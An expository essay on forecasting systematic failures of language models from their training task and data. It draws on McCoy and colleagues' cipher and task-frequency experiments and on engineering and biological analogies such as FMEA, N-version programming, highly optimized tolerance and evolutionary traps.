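# Predicting Where Learned AI Systems Will Fail from How They Were Made

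## What does it mean to predict a system's failures from its design?

GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, could often decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. It almost never decoded messages in rot-12, which moves letters twelve places and is just as easy to undo. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) traced the difference to the text such models learn from, where rot-13 is over 100 times more common.

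A systematic failure is an error that recurs on a describable class of inputs rather than varying by chance from run to run. GPT-4's trouble with rot-12 is systematic because it recurs on messages in a rarely used shift cipher. Rot-12 is also a blind spot, which is a class of inputs on which a system fails systematically although it does well on inputs that look similar or harder to its users. Blind spots surprise people because they judge machines as they judge each other. A person who decodes a rot-13 message has evidently grasped the rule and could safely be trusted with rot-12. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name, reports more broadly that general-purpose models that excel in complex contexts still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects.

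A learned system's design is everything its makers choose: the training task, the training data, the architecture, the rewards and how they run the system. The makers of a language model set the conditions under which it learns, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and nobody plans a purpose for each part as they would in a blueprint. Predicting failures from design means using the makers' choices to identify a class of inputs on which the system will go wrong, before seeing it fail on them.

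### The making of a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "letter" and "book" should get a high probability after "I wrote a", and "waffle" a low one. To produce a reply, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

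Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions through an operation called attention. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, software runs the network over a huge body of text, mostly from the Internet. The software compares the network's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable next time. The network picks up many tasks as by-products of prediction, without being taught them separately. Passages containing "In summary" give it practice in summarising, and pages with sums give it practice in adding. How much practice it gets at each task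 depends on how often people write such things down.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. Models tend to do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and a reasoning model is a language model trained with this method to use a long chain of thought.

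These later phases complicate any forecast. McCoy and colleagues analyzed only next-word prediction because they conjectured that the longest training phase shapes a model most. That was a reasonable starting point for the 2023 and 2024 models they tested. But heise online reported in 2026 that efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training, so a forecast based on pretraining alone now leaves out a growing part of the design.

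Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, the inputs shift when a model trained on text in which rot-13 is the usual cipher is given rot-12. The model may still succeed, because neural networks usually handle new examples that resemble old ones, and much of their usefulness depends on this. The task can change too, as when people ask a system trained to continue text to count words or write programs. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the human back, which evolved from a body plan for life on four legs and is strained by walking on two.

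### Goals, surroundings and inner limits

The idea that one can predict a thing's behaviour from its purpose is much older than language models. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, describes an artefact as the meeting point of an inner environment, which is its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, which is the surroundings in which it works. Where the two fit, an observer can predict much of the artefact's behaviour from its goal and surroundings alone. Someone looking at a snowy landscape can guess that the animals there will be white while knowing little about their biology beyond the facts that they are often hostile to each other, rely on sight and have adapted to the place. Economists routinely predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices after a sales tax without studying how anyone in the firm makes decisions.

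When a system fits its task well, its behavior also reveals little about its internal design. Simon gives the example of a bridge, which in ordinary use is simply a level surface for vehicles. The properties of its materials show only when somebody overloads it. He also describes an electric motor with controls for quick reversal. As long as the motor can do what its users demand, an observer learns only what those demands are. If they demand a faster reversal than electromagnetic and mechanical laws permit, the observer starts to learn about the motor's construction, specifically whatever limits its performance.

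This is awkward for forecasting failures, because the goal and the surroundings are the easiest things to find out and they mainly predict success. Failures like the bridge's depend on what is inside the system. The bridge example leaves out another kind of failure, in which a learned system fits its training goal well but its user has a different goal. Predicting Internet text and decoding a cipher are different tasks, so a model can be very good at the first and poor at the second without having reached any limit of its machinery. Knowing the training goal does help predict failures of this kind.

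The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, draws a related distinction between three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player would work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player assumes every part works as designed and traces the program to find the move. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the program, treats the machine as having goals and information, and works out which move would be most rational.

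The design stance simplifies prediction by assuming that nothing has broken. One of Dennett's examples is "Strike the match and it will light", a prediction that fails if the match is wet. Once a part has broken, the predictor can no longer rely on what the parts are for and has to use physical facts, such as that the computer is unplugged or full of flood water. Dennett therefore concludes that only the physical stance can predict malfunction. The intentional stance assumes a good design as well as working parts, so weaknesses in the design can make its predictions fail even when every part works.

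GPT-4's failure on rot-12 is a weakness of this sort. The hardware works, but the user wrongly expects a system that can undo one shift to be able to undo another. Dennett's point about malfunction therefore does not rule out predicting such failures from design. The harder problem is that his design stance requires a list of functional parts and what each one does, and a trained network does not come with one. Dennett remarked in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, even though people had written those programs by hand.

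David Marr's *Vision* (1982) similarly separates explanations into three levels, illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because only addition meets certain expectations about shopping, such as that the order of the goods doesn't change the bill and that buying an item and returning it costs nothing. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how it adds, perhaps with decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical device. The levels constrain each other only loosely, so a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the cash register.

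The middle level matters a great deal for failures. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Both performed the same computation, and evidence from human perception was their main reason for concluding that the brain does not use the earlier one. The choice of notation also makes some questions easier than others. Decimal numerals make powers of ten easy to recognize and powers of two hard, and binary numerals do the reverse.

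Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to language models. They find the computational level useful in practice because people defined the training objective and so understand it well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that an analyst who cannot interpret a trained network can describe its algorithm only trivially, by calling its internal vectors the representation and its whole pass from input to output the algorithm. Interpretation methods have had successes since, but the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) still places them far from explaining everything these models do. Anyone predicting failures from design today therefore knows most about the computational level and least about the algorithm, which is where Marr found the differences between kinds of failure.

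In *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, the psychologist John Anderson (1990) turned reasoning from the computational level into a procedure he called rational analysis. The analyst specifies a system's goals, the structure of its environment and its computational constraints, works out what behaviour would be optimal under them, and predicts that the system will behave that way. Anderson applied the method to memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. McCoy and colleagues match each of his three factors with a choice that the makers of a learned system face.

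| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in machine learning | In a standard language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task | Predicting the next token |
| Environment | Training distribution (the mix of examples) | Internet text |
| Computational limits | Architecture | Transformer |

They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos* (goal). It derives a system's likely strengths and weaknesses from the problem that shaped it. The three factors leave out the rewards used in post-training. They also leave out how people run the finished system, which can matter as much as anything in the table. For example, McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 able to execute code could do much better on their tasks.

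### Harder, failing, impossible

Someone who reasons from a system's design may conclude that task X is harder for it than task Y, that it will fail on X, or that no system of its kind can do X. Readers easily mistake one of these claims for another, although each requires different evidence.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that "X is harder than Y". An experimenter can test such a comparison without finding the best possible prompt, as long as both tasks are treated alike, so they could ask most of their questions plainly, without requesting a chain of thought. The tasks do have to be of middling difficulty, because a model that gets everything right or everything wrong shows no difference. But it is hard to say what result would count against the claim, because on their account any setting in which the difference appears supports it, even if the model does both tasks perfectly in other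 settings. A user also can't tell from the comparison whether to rely on the system, since it may still get the harder task right 99 times in 100.

Predicting that "the system will fail on X" is more useful, but it also requires specifying which version of the system is meant, how people run it, and how often it must go wrong to count as failing. GPT-4 fails on the rot-12 cipher when a user asks for only the answer, but it may well succeed if it can write and run a short program. Ku and colleagues borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour seen in a test. A wrong answer may be due to the phrasing of the question or the method of evaluation, so failure under one prompt is weak evidence of failure under others.

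One success is enough to refute a claim that no system of a given kind can do X. Testing cannot prove such a claim, however many failures there are, and those failures count for little unless the testers used the strongest prompting they could find. Support has to come from an argument about the design, at best a mathematical proof. Even a proof may not cover the systems people actually use, with their chains of thought and tools.

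### What a good prediction has to pass

A prediction should come before the result. Critics of rational analysis have long complained that it mostly reconstructs known findings, using an environment the theorist picks to fit them. Explanations from training data are open to the same complaint, because the Internet holds so much text that someone can find a reason for almost any outcome afterwards. If GPT-4 had done well on rot-12, somebody could have pointed to web pages that explain shift ciphers in general. A dated forecast removes this doubt, as does a test on models that did not exist when the forecast was written.

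A prediction from design should also be more specific than "unfamiliar inputs are harder". That is true of practically every learner, often including people, and gives a user no guidance beyond being careful. McCoy and colleagues concede that any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to how common a task is. They also made a more specific prediction, that improbable answers would hurt accuracy more widely than improbable questions, because a network can often generalise to new inputs but favours the likelier answer whenever it is at all uncertain. The general rule about unfamiliar inputs doesn't imply that ordering, and the experiments could have shown the reverse.

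A prediction from design should also hold for later models, because a failure that disappears with the next release may have been an accident of one training run. GPT-4, which is larger than GPT-3.5, was more accurate on almost all the tasks that McCoy and colleagues set, but the same kinds of task and answer remained harder. This is encouraging, though it compares only two models from one company. Predictions are difficult to judge over longer periods because developers also change their designs. If the failure goes away while the feature that supposedly caused it stays, the prediction was wrong. But if developers have replaced or supplemented the feature, for example by adding a tool that runs code, the prediction may have been right about a design that is no longer used. Almost any failed forecast could be excused this way, so the excuse should count only if the forecaster said beforehand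 which change would make the failure go away.

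## How do engineers and biologists predict where a design will fail?

Engineers routinely predict breakdowns by starting with a list of a machine's parts and what they know about how similar parts have failed. They seldom work through the physics of the whole machine. Biologists have no designer's parts list, so they often reason from the conditions in which an organism evolved.

### Going through a device part by part

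Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is a standard engineering procedure for finding a product's weak points before anyone builds or sells it. An electric kettle can show how it works.

The analysts first list the parts and write down what each one is for. The heating element heats the water. A steam switch cuts the power when steam from boiling water reaches it, and the lid keeps the steam in so that it reaches the switch. A separate cut-out stops the current if the kettle runs dry and the element overheats. For each part, the analysts then list the ways it could stop doing its job, which they call failure modes. A switch can stick open or closed, for example, with very different results. Next they trace the effects of each failure on the neighbouring parts, then the whole kettle, then the person using it. They also note what might cause the failure and how somebody would notice it.

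Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores and work on the failure modes with the highest results first. After changing the design, they score the failure modes again.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
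| Heating element | Burns out | Water stays cold | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Steam switch | Sticks closed | Water boils away until the cut-out acts | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Lid | Does not shut | Steam escapes, so the steam switch never acts | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Cut-out | Sticks closed | None until the kettle runs dry, then a risk of fire | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

The cut-out ranks highest even though it rarely fails, because a kettle with a broken cut-out still works normally. The owner discovers the fault only when the steam switch fails too. Years of ordinary use would reveal as little about the cut-out as ordinary traffic reveals about the materials in Simon's bridge.

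Multiplying the scores is crude. A fault that could kill someone but is rare and easy to spot might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a lid that doesn't shut. The team also considers failures one at a time and finds only those that somebody thinks of. It easily misses cases where every part works but the result is still wrong for the user. For example, a working kettle gives boiling water to someone who wants water at 80 degrees for green tea. GPT-4's trouble with the rot-12 cipher is closer to this kind of failure than to a stuck switch.

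### When the spare fails too

A designer worried about the cut-out could fit two of them. If each fails once in a thousand times, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million. But if both came from the same bad batch, the second adds very little protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when components meant to be independent fail together because of something they share.

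N-version programming is the software version of fitting a spare. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a pair around Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

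Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and each got a different 200 so that the entry test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

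Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 case in 100. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined appeared in programs from both universities.

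Programs can fail on the same input without sharing the same mistake. The cosine error made two or more programs fail together on only eight cases. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes programs that failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of their code. The faults were linked by what the programs had to compute for that particular input. The failures were systematic, but a list of each program's bugs would not have shown which programs would fail together.

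Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and prominent advocate of the method, joined former students in objecting that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also dismissed the participants as classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own published experiments had far higher failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and still found that failures were not independent. That is a strong answer, though all these programs were small and the evidence covers few applications.

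Voting in groups of three programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million cases to about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, it would have fallen to about 1 if they had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of about 40.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working on a hard problem tend to go wrong in the same places. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that a forecaster could look for shared faults by asking several builders what they found hard. For systems that must almost never fail, testing can't replace the builders' judgement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish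 that versions of a program fail independently at very high levels of reliability. This matters in practice again because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce, as The Shape of Code notes, and the value of those versions depends on whether the models' errors are correlated.

### Where protection runs thin

Safeguards take money, space or effort, so a designer has to choose which dangers to guard against. That choice also determines where the design will be weak. Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle built a mathematical theory on this idea and called it highly optimized tolerance.

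The standard example in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* is a forest. A planner places trees on a grid and leaves gaps as firebreaks. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and a fire burns every tree connected to the one the spark hits. The best layout puts many firebreaks where sparks are common, dividing that area into small patches, and leaves large patches where sparks are rare. Most fires then do little damage, but a rare spark in a large patch burns many trees. The layout is also sensitive to small flaws, because one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through.

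Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, strip the problem down until they can solve it exactly. Suppose hazard i strikes with probability pᵢ, and the designer spends an amount rᵢ of some protective resource on it. Leaving out constants that do not affect the answer, the loss when it strikes is rᵢ^(−b). The positive number b describes how fast losses shrink as protection grows. With a fixed total R to spend, the designer wants the smallest average loss:

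minimise Σ pᵢ rᵢ^(−b), subject to Σ rᵢ = R

At the best allocation, the designer can't gain by moving a little protection from one hazard to another. An extra unit must therefore save the same amount wherever it goes. The saving per extra unit on hazard i is minus the derivative of its term in the sum, so

b pᵢ rᵢ^(−b−1) = λ, with the same λ for every hazard

Solving for rᵢ gives

rᵢ = (b pᵢ / λ)^(1/(1+b)), which is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+b))

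The loss when the hazard strikes is then proportional to pᵢ^(−b/(1+b)), so rarer events do more damage each time.

With b = 1, protection is proportional to the square root of an event's probability. An event 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and causes ten times the loss when it happens. Giving it less protection is still sensible, because it happens a hundredth as often and so adds only a tenth as much to the average loss.

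A designer has 11 units of protection to divide between two hazards with probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. The best split is 10 units and 1 unit, with an average loss of 0.011, while an even split gives about 0.018. But if the designer was mistaken and the second hazard is as common as the first, the optimised design has an average loss of 0.11, about three times the even split's 0.036. Doyle and Carlson themselves warn of this danger, particularly for rare events, where a wrong probability leaves few resources in place.

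The calculation assumes that the designer knows the probabilities, cares only about the average loss and finds the best allocation. It also assumes that a single formula relates protection to loss for every hazard. Doyle and Carlson regard two other assumptions as the strongest. The first is that hazards strike independently, and the second is that protecting against a hazard does not change how often it strikes. The second fails whenever an opponent looks for the weakest spot. They found that the theory closely matched the sizes of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land, but they conceded that nobody had planned the firebreaks as one optimal system.

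Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, object to the focus on averages. A planner who especially dislikes disasters can avoid the worst of them with little loss of average yield. In their simulated forest, the layout with the best average yield kept 90.4% of the maximum possible, while a strongly risk-averse layout kept 88.8% and eliminated fires that destroy everything. Extreme fragility thus results from the designer's goal, and a forecaster who gets that goal wrong will expect the wrong disasters. They also solved a version of the forest model exactly and found that the frequency of large fires falls with size much faster in it than in reality.

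Carlson and Doyle's theory became known for deriving a power law, a relationship in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, for the sizes of disasters. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that the derivation assumes other power laws, one for how losses grow with the size of a failure and one for how the resources needed for protection increase as the designer tries to keep failures smaller. This weakens the theory as an explanation of why disasters have the sizes they do. For forecasting failures, the rule for dividing protection matters more, and it follows for any designer who meets the assumptions.

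Protecting a system against the failure of its parts can also make those parts less reliable. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes how data centres moved from expensive, reliable disks to arrays of cheap ones that hold partly redundant data. Because the array survives the loss of a disk, its designers can accept disks that fail more often. Frank expects evolution to work similarly. If a body gained an extra defence against cancer, natural selection would act less strongly on the older defences, and they would tend to decay. A forecaster who accepts this would look for weak parts behind strong safeguards. But Frank admits that compelling biological examples are hard to find, and the disk arrays are his best example.

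Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, had more success with a living system. They varied the parameters of three computer models of the cell cycle, the process by which cells grow and divide, to find the steps where small changes did the most harm. These steps were targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. Other researchers had already picked those targets, so the match confirms that the method finds real weak points but doesn't show that it would have found them first. The method also needed models in which every step had a name and an equation.

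### Why evolution leaves bodies vulnerable

Natural selection has produced a heart that can beat for eighty years, yet people choke on food and get bad backs. In *Why We Get Sick* (1994), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and the evolutionary biologist George Williams looked for general reasons why selection has not removed such weaknesses.

One reason bodies fail is a mismatch with their surroundings. An appetite for sugar and fat helped people who rarely got enough of either, but it harms people who have plenty of both. Another reason is infection, since bacteria and viruses reproduce much faster than their hosts and can evolve to evade the hosts' defences. A third is trade-offs, such as thicker bones, which would break less often but would be heavy and take a lot of resources to grow.

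Selection is also limited to modifying what already exists. Food and air cross in the human throat because we inherited that layout from distant ancestors, and a better one would require many changes at once. Some harmful genes persist because they also do good. The sickle-cell gene causes a serious blood disease in people with two copies, but one copy protects against malaria. Genes that help people reproduce when young can spread even if they damage health later. Some apparent faults, such as fever and coughing, are defences, and suppressing them can make an infection worse.

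These reasons lead to different predictions. If a disease comes from mismatch, it should be rarer among people who still live in something like the old conditions. If a weakness comes from a trade-off, removing it should make something else worse. Such trade-offs can be hard to avoid in networks too. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that large networks with linear dynamics can be robust to changes in their connections or efficient at responding to signals, but cannot maximize both at once. A weakness due to history should appear throughout a group of related species, including those that gain nothing from it.

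The list is much better for sorting known weaknesses than for finding new ones. A biologist couldn't use it to predict, for example, that the throat is more likely to fail than the elbow. It also offers so many reasons that a biologist can fit one to almost any flaw, and critics make the same complaint about Anderson's rational analysis. Mismatch has produced the most specific predictions, because biologists can sometimes identify the exact signal an animal responds to and check what else in its surroundings gives off the same signal.

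### Old signals in new places

Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's bill. In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen offered them models and found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike gull's head. The rod is a supernormal stimulus, an object that exaggerates a natural signal and draws a stronger response than the real thing. Chicks in the wild had never met anything like it, so selection had no chance to correct their response. Someone who knows which features the chicks respond to can guess that exaggerating them will strengthen the response, but needs experiments to find out how far it keeps growing.

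Male giant jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with beer bottles, whose colour and shine exaggerate those of a female. This is a standard example of an evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue leads an organism to a harmful choice because its environment has changed. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002), applied the idea to any decision an animal makes using cues. They treated ecological traps, in which an animal chooses a poor place to live, as a special case of evolutionary traps.

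Some traps reproduce a natural cue without exaggerating it. Mayflies find water mainly by looking for horizontally polarised light, which vibrates mostly in the horizontal direction. Light reflected off a pond is polarised this way, and glass can produce the same effect. ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps* reproduces a scientific review's photograph of mayflies covering a shop window, where they are mating and laying eggs.

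Once biologists know what water insects look for, they can measure the light coming off any new surface and predict whether it will attract them, before observing any insects there. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, studied a case with two cues. Night-flying insects use the moon to navigate, and street lamps resemble it. Lamplight also becomes polarised when it reflects off asphalt, which makes a road look like a pond. The researchers found that the navigation cue can make the road more attractive as a nesting site, an effect that someone considering only one cue at a time would miss.

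Many well-known traps were explained only after somebody noticed an animal doing something self-destructive. National Geographic (2013) describes a Cuban tree frog photographed while trying to eat a Christmas light. Its ancestors had evolved to attack small glowing things long before Christmas lights existed. This explanation is convincing, but it would have been hard to predict that this frog would have trouble with this object, given all the animals and all the new things that people put near them.

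The magazine was reporting on *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013), the review that the mayfly picture comes from. The review collects many such cases and shows that traps occur in very different animals. It cannot show how often the theory predicts correctly, because biologists have little reason to write up the animals that met something new and ignored it. To measure that rate, they would have to list new objects and species beforehand, predict which pairs will lead to trouble, and count both hits and misses.

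In *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, Robertson says that much of the literature cited in support of ecological traps "may be weak at best". To show that a habitat is a trap, a biologist has to show both that animals prefer it and that they do worse there than in other available habitats. Finding animals in a bad habitat doesn't establish that they prefer it, since many could have had nowhere else to go. Robertson blames the weak evidence on the lack of a clear account of how traps work. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps*, he looks for one in how animals gather and process information.

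Animals can also learn. The review *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how they often apply an old rule to a new situation, such as attacking whatever smells like food. Whether an animal keeps making the mistake depends on what happens after the first time, so predicting a systematic failure requires knowing the animal's ability to learn as well as its inherited responses. Shortcut learning, in which a neural network relies on a cue that happened to work in its training data, has much the same structure as an evolutionary trap.

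### What a forecaster has to know in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) requires a list of parts, the job of each part and some experience of how such parts fail. A trained network has no such list, so FMEA is better suited to the components around it. For example, an AI assistant may include a search tool that can return an outdated page, or a filter that can let a dangerous request through, and a team can analyze each of these with FMEA. The network itself would be listed as a single part with the failure mode "gives a wrong answer", and the team would have to find out some other way when that will happen.

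To foresee common-cause failures, an engineer needs to know what the supposedly independent components share. The developers of two models can check whether both learned from the same text or started from the same earlier model. Knight and Leveson's result shows why this check is not enough. Their programmers shared no code, but several still made errors on the same hard parts of the problem.

Predicting failures with highly optimized tolerance requires the probability of each hazard, the total resource and the rule that connects protection to loss. Developers have good substitutes for the first two, because they can count how often something occurs in the training text and they know how many parameters the network has. They also chose the loss that training minimises, which is an average over examples, as in Doyle and Carlson's calculation. If parameters work like firebreaks, a model should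 be weakest on whatever is rare in its training text, and GPT-4's results on rot-12 fit that. But a firebreak protects only its own patch, while a network can use what it learns from common cases on rare ones. Developers don't know in advance how much a network will do this, so they can't assume the square-root rule still holds. The frequencies in the training text may also differ from those in users' questions.

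Predicting mismatches and traps requires knowing the past environment, the new one and the cue that links them. For language models, the past environment is the training text, and it is the best documented of the three. Developers have it on disk, though outsiders often do not, whereas biologists have to reconstruct an ancestral habitat from fossils and living relatives. The new environment is harder to specify because users keep making new kinds of requests. The cue is usually unknown too, because many rules would have predicted the training text equally well, and the text alone is not enough to identify which one the network learned.

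Developers know what they rewarded and can measure whether a gain on one test came with a loss on another, but they find only the trade-offs they test for. The task and the data are therefore the best-known facts about a trained network, so a forecast based on its design has to rely mostly on them.

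## Does the training task predict where language models fail?

McCoy and colleagues asked how training on next-word prediction should affect a language model's accuracy on other tasks, such as decoding a cipher or reversing a list. They derived an answer from Bayes' rule, a formula for combining new evidence with what was already likely, and then tested it.

### How a likely answer can beat the right one

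A model trained on next-word prediction should favour the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The prior, P(output), is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input. The likelihood, P(input | output), is how probable the input would be if that output were the right answer. In a cipher task, the likelihood alone should determine the answer. Every wrong answer would encode to a different message, so its likelihood is zero, and multiplying even a large prior by zero gives zero. But a trained network's estimates are rarely perfect. If it gives some wrong answers a likelihood slightly above zero, a common wrong phrase can score higher than a rarer correct one.

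One of the test messages decodes to a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". The rot-13 code for "chanted" is "punagrq". Moving each letter thirteen places turns p into c, u into h, n into a, a into n, g into t, r into e and q into d. The code for "changed" is "punatrq", which differs only in the fifth letter.

Suppose a model gives "punagrq" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", and "changed" is 200 times as probable in that sentence. The products are in the ratio 0.9 × 1 to 0.02 × 200, or 0.9 to 4, so the wrong word gets a probability of about 82%. The right word is more probable only if the likelihood for "changed" is below 0.0045. These figures are illustrative, but GPT-4 did answer "changed". McCoy and colleagues made a set of such messages by replacing one word of an ordinary sentence with a less likely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4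 both restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct answer.

The analysis implies that accuracy should depend on how probable the answer is as text, how often the training text illustrates the task, and how probable the input is. The answer's probability should matter whenever the network is at all uncertain, which is nearly always. The task's frequency should matter because the likelihoods are less accurate for rarely illustrated tasks, and networks do worse on new tasks than on new examples of a familiar task.

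An improbable input should matter least, since networks can often generalise to new inputs. Tasks that can only be answered from memory should be the exception.

### Eleven tasks and five models

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting words, forming acronyms and multiplying three-digit numbers. For most of the tasks, a short procedure gives the right answer for any words or numbers.

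To vary the probability of the answers, the researchers took sentences from a news service and used a small language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. They then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make a third set. For example, "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Since the altered and shuffled sentences contain the same words, unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a drop in accuracy between them.

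GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on whether the right answer was a probable sentence:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In the article task, "In box the I saw key a" should become "In the box I saw a key". Post-training may have widened the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers on this task, because the correct answer to a shuffled sentence is also jumbled, and a helpful assistant might fix it. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in every combination of model and task except two. Gemini 1.0 got every cipher message wrong, so its accuracy couldn't differ between the two conditions, and Claude 3 formed probable and improbable acronyms about equally well.

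When the models had to count the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than the numbers around them. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more closely with how common the number is in text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70).

The effect of task frequency was clearest in shift ciphers. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Every model except Gemini 1.0 had a peak in accuracy at 13. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general procedure, which counting ciphers in the training text could not have revealed.

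The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in text as reverse alphabetical order, and all five models were better at sorting words into it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were reasonably good at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common variant of Pig Latin and 23% into a rare one, although the variants differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel.

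The probability of the input had little or no effect on performance in most tasks. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The exception was giving the birthday of a named public figure, where all five models did much worse on less probable names. McCoy and colleagues expected the input to matter in this kind of task, because a birthday can't be worked out from a name.

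Some of these results tested a forecast, because McCoy and his co-authors had published a first version of the paper in 2023 and the version of Claude 3 they tested dates from February 2024. However, they could not have derived the figure of 13% for improbable cipher answers from their analysis.

### Reasoning models and newer evidence

GPT-4 was much more accurate on ciphers when it could write out its steps, but it still did better with common shifts and probable answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test of this pattern in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

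Task frequency mattered much less. On five tasks, o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions, but its high accuracy could have hidden a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical sorting than at reverse sorting. When the cipher answers were less probable, it did better on rot-13 than on rot-12.

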